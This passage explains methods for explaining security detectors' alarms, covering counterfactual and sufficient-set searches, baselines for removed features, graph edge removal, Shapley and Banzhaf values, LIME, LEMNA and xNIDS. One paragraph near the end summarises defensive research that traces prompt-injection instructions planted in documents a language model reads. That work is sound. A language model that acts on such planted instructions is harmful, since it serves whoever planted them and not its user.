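To find out whether SEDC missed smaller explanations, Martens and Provost tried to improve its results by swapping two words for one other word, three for two, and so on. This took up to two hours per explanation and shortened the explanation by one word in less than 1% of cases. The result is limited evidence that SEDC rarely misses smaller explanations, because they skipped any swap size with more than 5,000 combinations. By their own count, a page of 100 words has 147,440 combinations for swaps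 of three words, so they tested only the smallest swaps on pages of that length.

Neither of these models was a neural network. Ramon, Martens and colleagues ran SEDC on 13 data sets in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020). Ten recorded behavior, such as the films people had watched or the Facebook pages they had liked, and the nonlinear models for these were neural networks. Such data resemble a list of contacted domains, since each person has a few active inputs out of many thousands. In this study, SEDC stopped at the first explanation, or after 50 rounds if it found none.

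The median time was below one second for every data set. The data set most similar to the computer with 200 servers comes from a dating site, whose users had about 227 active inputs each. On that data set, SEDC took a median of 0.84 seconds to explain a decision by the neural network, but found an explanation in only 77% of cases.

Averaged over all the data sets, SEDC explained 99% of cases for linear models and 89% for nonlinear ones. Two other methods, which estimate an importance score for every input and then remove inputs in order of score, explained 93% and 91% of the nonlinear cases. The gap was largest for the Facebook data, where SEDC explained 70% of cases and the better of the other two methods explained 94%.

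Ramon and colleagues traced these failures to cases in which removing any single input leaves the score unchanged. SEDC then has no basis for choosing an input, so it continues with an arbitrary one and may reach the limit of 50 rounds before it finds a useful combination. This can easily happen with a security detector that recognises the same behavior at several servers and needs only one of them to raise the alarm.

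On data from the photo site Flickr, all three methods also explained just 29% of the nonlinear cases, but probably for a different reason. These cases had only about three active inputs on average, so SEDC could test almost every combination and is unlikely to have missed an explanation. The network probably gives the same classification even when every active input is removed, in which case no counterfactual set exists.

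### When greedy search removes too much

The following scores show how a greedy search goes wrong. A detector flags any computer that scores above 0, and the computer in this example contacted three domains.

| Domains removed | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| A | 6 |
| B | 7 |
| C | 7 |
| A and B | 3 |
| A and C | 3 |
| B and C | −1 |
| A, B and C | −2 |

The search first removes A, because this lowers the score most. Removing either B or C then leaves a score of 3, so the search needs a third round and returns {A, B, C}. Removing only B and C would have been enough. These two domains partly substitute for each other, so removing one while the other is present lowers the score by only 3 points, but removing both from the full input lowers it by 11. The search misses this pair because it compares only single removals in each round and never restores A.

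An extra pass after the search can fix this by putting each removed domain back in turn and running the detector again. With A back and B and C still missing, the score is −1 and the verdict remains benign, so A comes off the list. Putting back B or C as well raises the score to 7, so both stay on the list. The pass returns {B, C} and takes one query per removed domain, or three here. It would have taken four queries for the four domains that Pevný and Somol printed.

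SEDC also finds {A, B, C} first here. If it continues, it goes back to the combinations it passed over, adds C to B and finds {B, C}. If it stops at the first explanation, as in the experiments by Ramon and colleagues, its result includes the unnecessary domain A. Martens and Provost designed a pass that removes unnecessary words, but they never came across an explanation that needed it.

If no input ever lowers the score, a single pass guarantees a minimal set. A domain that had to stay out while others were also missing must still stay out once some of those are back, because putting them back can't lower the score. If some inputs do lower the score, it may be possible to put back two domains together but neither alone. Ruling this out requires testing every smaller combination of domains in the set, which is 14 combinations for four domains but about a billion for 30.

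Putting inputs back does not always turn a minimal set into a smallest one. In the example with six pairs of domains, suppose the score is the number of complete pairs minus 0.5. A greedy search removes A first, because A belongs to three pairs. The pairs B–E, C–F and D–G remain, and removing either member of a pair works equally well. If the search removes E, F and G, it returns {A, E, F, G}. Putting any of these four back completes at least one pair, so the set is minimal. The smallest set is {B, C, D}, which shares no member with it.

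### Searching a large report level by level

All the searches so far become slow when the input has many parts. Pevný and colleagues worked with sandbox reports that had about 99,000 nodes on average, and the largest had more than fifty million. They point out that for the method of Carter and colleagues, which also looks for small sufficient sets, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of inputs. If a search removed 99,000 inputs one at a time and tested all the remaining ones in each round, it would make about 4.9 billion queries. At a thousandth of a second per query, a single report would take almost two months.

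The solution first ranks the parts of the report, for example by the gradient, which measures how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each part, or by Banzhaf values, which are importance scores estimated from random subsets of the report. It then starts with an empty report and adds parts in ranked order until the network is confident enough of the original verdict. Finally, it goes through the added parts in random order and drops each one that the verdict does not need, repeating this until it can drop nothing more. This shrinks the sufficient set, just as putting domains back shrinks a counterfactual set.

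One can also skip the ranking and add parts greedily, testing all the candidates in each round and adding the best one. This takes more queries per step, but each choice takes into account the parts already added.

The search can also go level by level, first choosing large branches of the report and then pruning within them. The next level always has a solution, because keeping everything in the chosen branches preserves the verdict. Suppose a computer made 100 requests to each of 50 servers. A greedy search over individual requests would need 5,000 queries for its first step. A search by level needs 50 queries to choose the first server and, if that server alone preserves the verdict, 100 more to choose the first request.

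Pevný and colleagues compared these options on the artificial records with planted patterns described earlier. They required the chosen values to preserve 90% of the network's original confidence, because explanations found with a lower threshold often missed the planted pattern. The table shows the average number of values outside the pattern that each option's explanations included.

| Search | Order of addition | Extra values, addition only | Extra values after dropping | Time with dropping |
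|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole record at once | random | 22.04 | 0.15 | 0.06 s |
| whole record at once | greedy | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.28 s |
| whole record at once | Banzhaf values | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.05 s |
| level by level | random | 4.39 | 0.28 | 0.01 s |
| level by level | greedy | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.05 s |
| level by level | Banzhaf values | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 s |

A pass that drops unneeded values matters far more than the order in which the search adds values. Even with a random order, the pass reduces the excess from 22 values to 0.15, and the whole search takes 0.06 seconds. A good ranking helps only a little more. This strongly supports adding such a pass to any greedy search, including the one for infected computers, which has none.

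Pevný and colleagues also tried a more thorough final step, which adds as many as five values at a time and then removes the least useful ones. When the search treated the whole record at once, this step lowered the excess to about 0.04 for almost every order of addition, but the search usually took around 0.4 seconds or more. The search by level never brought the excess below 0.08, because it cannot undo a choice made on a higher level.

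The artificial records were small enough for all the methods to be fast. The differences became much larger on 60 of the sandbox reports:

| Method | Time | Queries | Entries in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, tuned | 413 s | 984 | 70.24 |
| single entries, greedy | 8,375 s | 72,064 | 1.00 |
| level by level, greedy | 500 s | 170,459 | 1.16 |
| level by level, Banzhaf values | 101 s | 595 | 1.33 |
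| level by level, gradient | 38 s | 2,686 | 1.56 |

All the methods except GNNExplainer included the pass that drops unneeded entries. The greedy search over single entries was so slow that Pevný and colleagues ran it on only 43 reports, which averaged 38,000 nodes. It always found a one-entry explanation but took more than two hours per report. The search by level with the gradient ranking took 38 seconds, and its explanations were only slightly longer.

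The number of queries does not predict the running time well here. The greedy search by level made almost 300 times as many queries as the one with Banzhaf values but took only five times as long, probably because it runs the network mostly on small pieces of a report, while the random subsets used to compute Banzhaf values contain much more of it. GNNExplainer made fewer than 1,000 queries, but it also computed the network's gradient 200 times.

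The size of an explanation affects whether people can use it to notice, for example, that this network relied on dates. For one clean program, the search by level returned only the time at which the sandbox machine shut down. GNNExplainer's explanation also included this time, but listed it with domain names, file hashes and a warning that the file might be packed (a way to hide a program's code). A reader could easily have thought the warning explained the network's decision and overlooked the shutdown time.

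Pevný and colleagues call their explanations faithful because every feature in them is necessary for the correct classification, but this holds only when everything outside the explanation has been removed. In the original detector with the domains A, B and C, {B, C} is a minimal sufficient set, so neither B nor C can be dropped from it. If B is removed from the full input, the score is 1.5 and the computer is still flagged, because A is present. The same is probably true of the sandbox reports. Each records when the machine started and shut down, so deleting the start time would have left another date the network could use. Removing the one entry in the explanation was not enough to fix the detector, so the researchers normalised every time field in the reports.

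## What counts as removing an input?

All these searches run the detector on inputs with something missing, but many neural networks cannot take an incomplete input. If a network expects 36 numbers for every flow, anyone who removes one has to put another value in its place, and the choice of value can determine whether the verdict changes.

### Three choices in every method

Covert and colleagues describe each of their 26 methods by three choices:

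1. how the method removes inputs,
2. which output of the model it watches, and
3. how it summarises the effects of many removals.

The table shows the choices behind four methods. The first two are not among the 26, but they fit the same scheme.

| Method | Removal | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pevný and Somol's search | leave out all flows to a server | network output for one computer | a set of servers |
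| SEDC | set a word's count to zero | score of one page | one or more sets of words |
| Occlusion, developed for images | set part of the input to zero | prediction for one input | the drop caused by each part alone |
| Permutation test | swap in values from other records | average error over a whole data set | the rise in error caused by each feature |

The choices are independent, so any combination gives a usable method. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining them. However, a method that measures the model's error doesn't suit an analyst investigating a new alarm, because it requires the correct answer, which the analyst is still trying to find. Developers with labelled data can use such a method to study the detector as a whole.

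Removal should also leave no trace of the original value. Some image methods blur the part being removed, but a large object such as a mountain remains recognisable. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the detector's outputs on altered inputs, leaves a subtler trace. When it removes a category from a table of data, it always draws a different category to replace it, so the original still affects what the detector receives. Covert and colleagues conclude that neither approach fully removes a feature.

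### Putting another value in its place

A baseline value is the value that stands in for a missing feature. Suppose a detector is built to find network scans, in which a computer tries many addresses and gets no reply from most of them. Its only input is the number of reply packets in a flow. It gives the flow a score of 3 if there were none and −1 otherwise, and flags the flow as malicious if the score is above 0.

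A certain flow got no reply, so the detector flags it. In the recorded traffic, flows have 12 reply packets on average, but 40% have none. Among flows that resemble this one in every other respect, 90% have none. There are at least four ways to remove the reply count:

| Replacement for the reply count | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 3 | malicious |
| the mean, 12 | −1 | benign |
| counts drawn from all recorded flows | 0.6 on average | malicious |
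| counts drawn from similar flows | 2.6 on average | malicious |

The detector uses nothing but the reply count, yet only one of the four replacements changes the verdict.

Zero fails here because the missing replies are the evidence. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes the general problem that, with a baseline of zero, a feature that is already zero never appears to contribute. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) adds that the network cannot distinguish a placeholder from a real input with the same value. Zero is still the usual choice, partly because a network without constant terms often outputs zero for an all-zero input, and many real networks come close to this. The 2017 paper calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary.

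Replacing a port number with zero causes a different problem, because ordinary traffic hardly ever uses port 0 and a detector might flag a flow for that alone. The mean doesn't help either, since the mean of ports 80, 443 and 51,000 is about 17,174, which none of the flows used. Zero also fails for category codes. If 0 stands for the protocol TCP and 1 for UDP, setting the code to zero turns a UDP flow into a TCP flow instead of removing the protocol. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compared common baselines on tabular data and found that the choice could change the explanations dramatically, and that no baseline was best everywhere. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that a neutral value may not exist.

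Zero is the right replacement when the detector would have received a zero if the thing had been absent. A web page without the word "welcome" has a count of zero for that word, so when SEDC sets the count to zero, the classifier gets exactly what it would get from the page without the word. The same is true of the detector with the domains A, B and C, where 0 means the computer did not contact the domain.

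Replacing a feature with its mean is also justified in a narrow case. Covert and colleagues show that it matches the average output over realistic replacements if the features are independent and the model is linear. The scan detector is not linear, and its output for the mean count is −1, while its mean output over all the recorded counts is 0.6.

The last two rows of the table average over many replacements. Write $x_S$ for the features that remain and $X_R$ for randomly drawn values of the removed ones. Drawing from all records gives

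$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_R)\big],$$

and drawing only from records that match the remaining features gives

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_R) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Covert and colleagues favour the second formula. They prove that, for a model that estimates probabilities, it is the only way to remove features that agrees with both the laws of probability and the data's true distribution. But it is hard to compute, because in data with many features hardly any record matches another exactly, so in practice researchers have to approximate it.

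The second formula has another drawback for explaining an alarm. The score falls only from 3 to 2.6 because the rest of the record already suggests that nobody replied, even though the detector doesn't use the rest of the record. Drawing from similar flows measures how much information about the traffic the reply count adds to the other features. Drawing from all flows comes closer to measuring how much this detector relies on the reply count, but it can produce absurd records, such as a single packet with the byte count of a long video download.

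Blanking random features during training can also teach the detector to handle missing values. Another option is to train a separate model on every subset of the features. Both require access to the training process, and the separate models show only what other models would have done, not why the original detector flagged the input.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Training shapes a network's behavior on inputs that resemble the training data, but its output on very different inputs may be almost arbitrary. Removing part of an input can therefore change the verdict because the altered input is unlike the training data, rather than because the removed part was evidence of malice.

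*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives an example from medical imaging. Masking tumour-free parts of an image pushed the model towards "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. If a malware detector had the same bias towards "benign", almost any removal would clear the alarm, and a search would return small sets of features that had little to do with the alarm. A bias towards "malicious" would make the sets too large. One can test for either bias by blanking random features in many inputs and checking whether the share of malicious verdicts changes.

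It is hard to remove information thoroughly and keep the input realistic. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the baselines that removed more information from images also moved the images away from the training data faster. Filling the gaps with plausible content from a generative model did not solve the problem.

Network records also have to obey rules that images do not. The largest packet in a flow can't be smaller than the average one, and a UDP flow can't contain TCP flags, the markers that open and close a TCP connection. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when explanation methods break such rules. Suppose two detectors give the same scores on every record that obeys the rules. A method that uses only those scores must explain both detectors identically if it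 makes the same random choices. But a method that also queries impossible records can explain them differently, even though the detectors give the same scores on all real traffic.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues then compared ordinary LIME with a version that repairs the altered records, for example by setting TCP flags to zero outside TCP. They used four intrusion data sets and three types of classifier, for 12 comparisons. To score the explanations, they replaced the features that LIME ranked highest with their means and measured how well the importance scores correlated with the change in output. The correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons. For neural networks, it changed sign on all four data sets, and the average fell from 0.28 to −0.07.

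This result shows that how impossible records are handled can reverse a conclusion about an explanation. It does not show whether the repaired version is better or worse. That version also draws its altered records differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the repairs, and the test replaces features with their means, which can break the rules again.

Repairs can also change features other than the one being removed. If a record contains the largest packet size, the smallest and the difference between them, changing the largest forces a change in the difference. The detector then responds to both changes.

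Obeying the rules is also the weakest of three standards that El-Mahmoud and colleagues define, and the only one they tested. Of the two stricter standards, one requires the altered record to resemble recorded traffic, and the other requires that some real sequence of packets could have produced it.

### Leaving a connection out

These problems are much smaller when the input is a set, such as the flows of one computer. The detector of infected computers can run on whatever flows remain. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) notes that this kind of removal requires neither retraining nor invented data. The detector was also trained on computers with widely varying amounts of traffic. If a computer contacted 200 servers, removing one leaves traffic that the same user might have produced on another day.

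The argument weakens as the search removes more servers. A computer that contacts 196 servers instead of 200 is still ordinary, but a test for a small sufficient set may leave only one or two, and few real computers contact so few while someone is using them. Connections also depend on each other. A browser often fetches a page from one server and its pictures from another, so removing the first server can leave pictures without a page.

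The argument also applies only to removing whole flows. The server's port, for example, is one of the 36 statistics that describe a flow, and removing it alone would again require a baseline value. Pevný and Somol's method avoids this difficulty, but an analyst cannot use it to find out which property of a flow looked suspicious.

### Deleting a flow or cancelling its evidence

Even in a set, we can remove an item either by deleting it or by keeping it and setting its evidence score to zero. Suppose the network gives three flows scores of 6, 0 and 0 for evidence of infection, and mean pooling combines them into 2. Deleting one of the flows that scored 0 raises the mean to 3, because the same evidence is now spread over two flows. Setting that flow's score to zero changes nothing, because it was already zero.

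The next table compares the two kinds of removal for mean and maximum pooling.

| Pooling | Evidence | Pooled value | Flows removed | After deletion | After setting evidence to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean | 6, 0, 0 | 2 | one 0 | 3 | 2 |
| mean | 6, 0, 0 | 2 | the 6 | 0 | 0 |
| maximum | 6, 6, 0 | 6 | one 6 | 6 | 6 |
| maximum | 6, 6, 0 | 6 | both 6s | 0 | 0 |

With mean pooling, harmless flows lower the computer's score by diluting the evidence. Pevný and Somol mention as a possible weakness that the mean may hide a few very distinctive malware connections among many legitimate ones. Dilution also means that a sufficient set need not overlap with every counterfactual set, and that putting servers back one at a time no longer guarantees a minimal set. Both results hold only when no input lowers the score.

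Setting a flow's evidence to zero also differs from setting its 36 statistics to zero. The network converts the statistics into evidence using constant terms, so a flow whose statistics are all zero may still produce some evidence. Deleting the flow, zeroing its statistics and zeroing its evidence can therefore give three different results.

Maximum pooling removes the dilution but hides duplicates. Removing either of the two flows with evidence of 6 leaves the maximum unchanged, so a test of single removals would find both unimportant. This may have happened with the last two domains in Pevný and Somol's published example. Early and colleagues describe this weakness and suggest also running the model on each item alone. Each of the two flows then scores 6 alone and 0 by removal, for an average of 3. The average reveals both flows but can still miss flows that are suspicious only in combination.

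### Deleting an edge or silencing it

The same ambiguity appears in a graph neural network (GNN), which takes a graph as input. At each layer, every node combines the messages it receives from its neighbours along the graph's edges. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish two ways to remove an edge. Deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure, such as each node's number of neighbours. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero.

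Suppose a node has three neighbours, which send the messages 6, 0 and 3, and the network weights each message by one over the number of neighbours. The node receives $(6 + 0 + 3)/3 = 3$. If we delete the edges that carry 6 and 0, the remaining message gets a weight of 1, so the node still receives 3 and we measure no effect on it. If we suppress those edges instead, the weight stays at one third and the node receives only 1, so we measure a large effect.

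Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two removals always agree if every layer meets two conditions and the final output depends only on the states of the nodes:

- Adding a message of zero never changes the combined value. This is true of a sum but not of a mean.
- The weight of a message does not depend on which other edges exist.

GIN, a type of GNN that simply adds up the messages, meets both. GCN breaks the second because it weights messages by the number of neighbours. So does GATv2, which uses attention: each node divides a fixed total weight among its neighbours, so removing one leaves more for the others. When a network adds up weighted messages, the first-layer difference between the two removals at node $v$ is

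$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{remaining}} \big(c_{uv}^{\text{after}} - c_{uv}^{\text{before}}\big)\, m_u,$$

where $m_u$ is the message from neighbour $u$ and $c_{uv}$ is its weight before or after deletion. The removed edges contribute nothing in either case, so the whole difference comes from the edges that stay.

To find out whether this matters in practice, Di Mauro and colleagues used two versions of Integrated Gradients to rank edges by importance, then tested both rankings in two ways. Integrated Gradients gradually switches the edges on and adds up how strongly the output responds to each. One version switched an edge on before the network computed the weights, which corresponds to deletion, and the other switched it on afterwards, which corresponds to suppression. Each test removed the top 10% of edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, and scored the ranking by the total fall in the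 output.

The researchers used nine data sets of synthetic graphs, molecules and online discussions. For each combination of data set and network type, they trained 40 models and examined up to 50 graphs per model. The nine GIN combinations served as a control. In these, the two removals gave results within 0.00001 of each other, as expected from the proof. On one data set the models did little better than guessing, which left 11 usable combinations for GCN and GATv2.

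In 10 of these 11 combinations, the gap between the two rankings depended on how the test removed inputs. In nine, the better ranking also changed, and each ranking did better on the test that matched the way it was built. The table shows two of these nine combinations and the two that did not follow this pattern.

| Graphs and network | Lead of the deletion ranking when tested by deletion | Lead of the suppression ranking when tested by suppression |
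|---|---|---|
| combinations of planted shapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| molecules (BACE), GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| distance between two planted shapes, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| planted house or cycle, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

In the third row, the suppression ranking won both tests, but by a much larger margin when the test used suppression. In the last row, it also won both on average, but the difference between the two margins was too uncertain to count as an effect. The last row's result also varied with the number of layers.

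The other choices in the framework also affected the results. Di Mauro and colleagues normally measured the raw output for the predicted class, and the winner depended on the type of removal in 10 of 11 combinations. When they measured that output's margin over the other classes instead, the number fell to nine. These graphs store each connection as two edges, one in each direction. When the researchers ranked and removed each pair as a unit, the winner depended on the type of removal in all 11 combinations.

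The results were weaker with a second explanation method, GNNExplainer. Each ranking scored best on its own test in only four of the 11 combinations, and repeated runs on the same graph often disagreed. When the researchers kept the ranking fixed and changed only the test, the score still differed in seven combinations. None of the data sets came from security, so it isn't known how often the choice would matter for an attack detector. But the mathematics isn't specific to molecules, and a security detector built on GCN or GATv2 breaks the same condition.

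Di Mauro and colleagues consider neither kind of removal correct in general. Deletion seems the better match for an analyst who wants to know whether the alarm would have gone off if a program had never contacted a certain address, because the recorded graph would then have had no edge for that contact. Suppression is better suited to a developer who wants to know which messages the network used.

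### Events that depend on each other

Deleting part of a provenance graph can still produce a graph that no computer could have recorded. A provenance graph represents events on a machine as edges between processes, files and network addresses. Suppose a document starts a command shell, the shell downloads a program, and the program encrypts the user's files. If we delete only the event in which the shell started, the graph shows a download by a shell that nothing launched.

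A detector may have seen processes without a recorded parent in training, because some processes are already running when recording begins. But those are mostly long-running system services, so a command shell without a recorded parent could look even more suspicious than the original attack. Removing an event that was essential to the attack might therefore raise the score.

The alternative is to remove the event together with everything that followed from it, here the download and the encryption. The remaining history could have happened, but the explanation is less precise. If the alarm stops, the test doesn't show whether it depended on the start of the shell or only on the encryption. The problem is worse for earlier events. Removing the user's login and all its consequences would clear almost any alarm about what the user's programs did, even if the login was normal.

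Removing a single event from a provenance graph tests how the detector would respond if that event were missing from the log. To test how it would respond if the event had never happened, an explainer must also remove the event's consequences.

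## What do importance scores add, and what do they cost?

Unlike a set of inputs, importance scores show an analyst the weak influences as well as the strong ones. Methods for computing the scores differ in which inputs they remove and how they combine the results.

### Removing one input at a time

The simplest method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image networks in 2014. They covered one part of a picture at a time and watched the network's output. Researchers who work on text usually call the same idea leave-one-out. Write $f(S)$ for the detector's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, and $N$ for the full set of $n$ inputs. The importance of input $i$ is then

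$$o_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

This takes one query per input, plus one for the full input.

For the detector with the domains A, B and C, removing A lowers the score by 3, removing B by 2 and removing C by 1. If $f$ instead stands for the verdict, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, all three domains have an importance of zero, because removing any one of them leaves the verdict unchanged. A fourth domain that never affected the score would also get zero.

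Using the score solves the problem here because each domain adds a fixed amount to it. This doesn't always help. For example, under maximum pooling, two servers that supply the same strong evidence would still both get an importance of zero.

### Averaging over many combinations

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. To compute it for a detector, start with an empty input and add the inputs one at a time in some order. Record how much the output rises when input $i$ joins, and average this over all possible orders. As a formula,

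$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

With three domains there are six orders. If $f$ is the verdict, exactly one domain in each order sets off the alarm:

| Order of adding | Domain that sets off the alarm |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
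| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

A sets off the alarm in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each.

The Banzhaf value gives every combination of the other inputs the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big).$$

There are four cases for A: neither B nor C is present, only B is, only C is, or both are. Adding A sets off the alarm in the first three, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. Adding B sets off the alarm only when C is present and A is absent, so its value is 1/4. C's value is also 1/4, by the same reasoning.

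| Output explained | Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score | occlusion, Shapley or Banzhaf | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| verdict | occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| verdict | Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| verdict | Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and empty inputs, which is 1 here. Banzhaf values may not add up to this difference, so one can't read them as shares of the alarm. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that the two methods often rank features similarly in practice.

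Banzhaf values have an advantage when the detector's outputs are slightly off. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) treats the outputs for all subsets as one vector and calculates how much an error in that vector can change the importance scores. The size of the error is multiplied by at most $1/2^{n/2-1}$ for Banzhaf values, $\sqrt{2/n}$ for Shapley values and $\sqrt{n+1}$ for occlusion. With ten inputs, these factors are about 0.06, 0.45 and 3.3. Occlusion does badly because every score depends on the same query for the full input, so an error there affects them all. The Banzhaf and Shapley figures assume querying every subset, which is rarely possible.

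### Fitting a simpler model

LIME, published in 2016, approximates the detector near one particular input with a linear model and reads the importance scores off that model:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of inputs removed.
2. Run the detector on each copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the detector's output from which inputs are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
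4. Use the model's coefficients as importance scores.

The fitting step looks for the coefficients $w_i$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(f(S) - b - \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $\pi(S)$ is the weight of a copy. The last term is a penalty called the lasso, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero and so keeps the explanation short.

For the verdict of the three-domain detector, suppose we use all eight combinations with equal weight and no penalty. The best linear model is

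$$0.75A + 0.25B + 0.25C.$$

These coefficients are the Banzhaf values, which least squares always gives when all combinations have equal weight. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to estimate Banzhaf values from a sample of combinations. Across eight data sets, it was more accurate than earlier methods that averaged random samples.

KernelSHAP, published in 2017, changes the weights so that the same regression gives Shapley values. The weight of a combination is

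$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

and the linear model must match the detector exactly on the full input and on the empty one. Combinations with almost everything present or almost everything missing get the most weight. KernelSHAP belongs to SHAP, a collection of tools for computing Shapley values.

The linear model above only approximates the detector. With A removed, the model predicts 0.5, halfway between benign and malicious, while the detector still outputs 1. No linear model can fit all eight verdicts of even this small detector, because the effect of B depends on whether A and C are present.

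### Why a ranking does not show where to stop

A second detector makes the loss of information clearer. Suppose it computes

$$\text{score} = 2A + B + C - 2.5,$$

so it raises the alarm when A is present together with B or C. The first detector raises it when A is present, or when B and C are both present. On the verdict, the two have the same Shapley values and the same Banzhaf values, but clearing the alarm takes different removals:

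| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of A, B, C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Banzhaf values of A, B, C | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Minimal counterfactual sets | {A, B} and {A, C} | {A} and {B, C} |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {A} and {B, C} | {A, B} and {A, C} |

An analyst who saw only the importance scores couldn't tell whether the alarm would have gone off without A. Occlusion does distinguish the two detectors, because it gives A an importance of 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

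The scores can still help to find a set. The two methods that Ramon and colleagues compared with SEDC do this by removing inputs in order of importance until the verdict changes.

Removing inputs in order of Shapley value, highest first, can find a smaller set than a greedy search does. In the earlier example, the greedy search returned all three domains although B and C were enough. The Shapley values of the score are 3 for A and 4.5 each for B and C. A comes last because Shapley values also count the combinations in which B or C is already missing. Removing the domains in this order gives {B, C}, the smallest set.

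But if we relied on the importance values alone, we would still remove too much. The values for B and C add up to 9, so we would expect removing both to lower the score from 10 to 1, and we would remove A too. We need another query to find that removing B and C lowers the score to −1, which already turns off the alarm.

Tests on text show how much redundant evidence can matter. A language model that reads web pages or documents may follow an instruction that someone planted there, and investigators can look for the passage responsible by treating each passage as a separate input. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this with a LIME-style linear model. It needed only 32 altered copies of one 98-sentence text, and in its tests a planted instruction ranked first more than 95% of the time. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) planted each instruction five times in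 a long document. Removing one copy at a time then changed little because the others remained, and only 17–21% of the passages picked by leave-one-out were planted. TracLLM's own method, which scores groups of passages and keeps splitting the most important groups, reached 94–98% but took six to eleven minutes per case. Running the model on each passage alone did almost as well in about five seconds, because each copy was enough by itself, but this shortcut fails when the answer depends on two passages together. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the repeated runs by using the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly it draws on each word. It reports about 10 seconds per case instead of more than 100, and 95% correct passages instead of TracLLM's 80% on one set of questions. However, *ContextCite* had found that a simpler use of attention weights worked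 well for one model and poorly for another. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses leave-one-out as a defence, by checking whether any untrusted passage supports an agent's next action more strongly than the user's request does.

### Methods made for security

LIME assumes that the detector is almost linear near the input and that features act independently. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) argues that security detectors often violate both assumptions. For example, a network that reads program code responds to sequences of bytes, and the meaning of one byte depends on its neighbours.

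LEMNA also removes random features and fits a simpler model to the results, but it combines several linear models:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,(\beta_k x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k,j-1}| \le L \ \text{ for each } k.$$

Here $x$ is an altered input with $M$ features, $y$ the detector's output for it, $\pi_k$ the weight of the $k$-th linear model, $\beta_k$ its coefficients and $\varepsilon_k$ its error. The condition on the right, a fused lasso, limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ, so neighbouring bytes tend to appear together in the explanation. LEMNA then picks the linear model that fits best near the original input and uses its coefficients as importance scores.

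Guo and colleagues used 500 altered copies and six linear models for each explanation, which took about ten seconds. They explained two kinds of network, one that finds where functions begin in program code and one that detects malicious PDF files from 135 features. LEMNA outperformed LIME on both tasks in their tests. For the PDF files, they set the limit $L$ so high that it had practically no effect, because neighbouring PDF features have little to do with each other. The grouping therefore cannot explain LEMNA's results on malware.

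Network detectors raise another difficulty, because many of them judge a packet or flow in light of the traffic before it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *xNIDS*, designed a method that first works out how much of the history matters:

1. Run the detector on the current input with only its most recent predecessors. If the output differs from the original by 0.01 or more, double the number of predecessors; otherwise halve it. Stop after at most ten changes.
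2. Remove the remaining history one host at a time, then one protocol at a time, and leave out whatever the output doesn't need.
3. Make altered copies of what is left, changing recent inputs more often than old ones.
4. Fit a linear model and use its coefficients as importance scores.

The first two steps amount to a search for a sufficient set, with "sufficient" defined by the score instead of the verdict. In the last step, xNIDS puts related features into groups, such as all the fields of a TCP header, and minimises

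$$\frac{1}{2m}\lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2^2 + (1-\alpha)\lambda \sum_{q} \sqrt{p_q}\,\lVert \beta_q \rVert_2 + \alpha\lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1,$$

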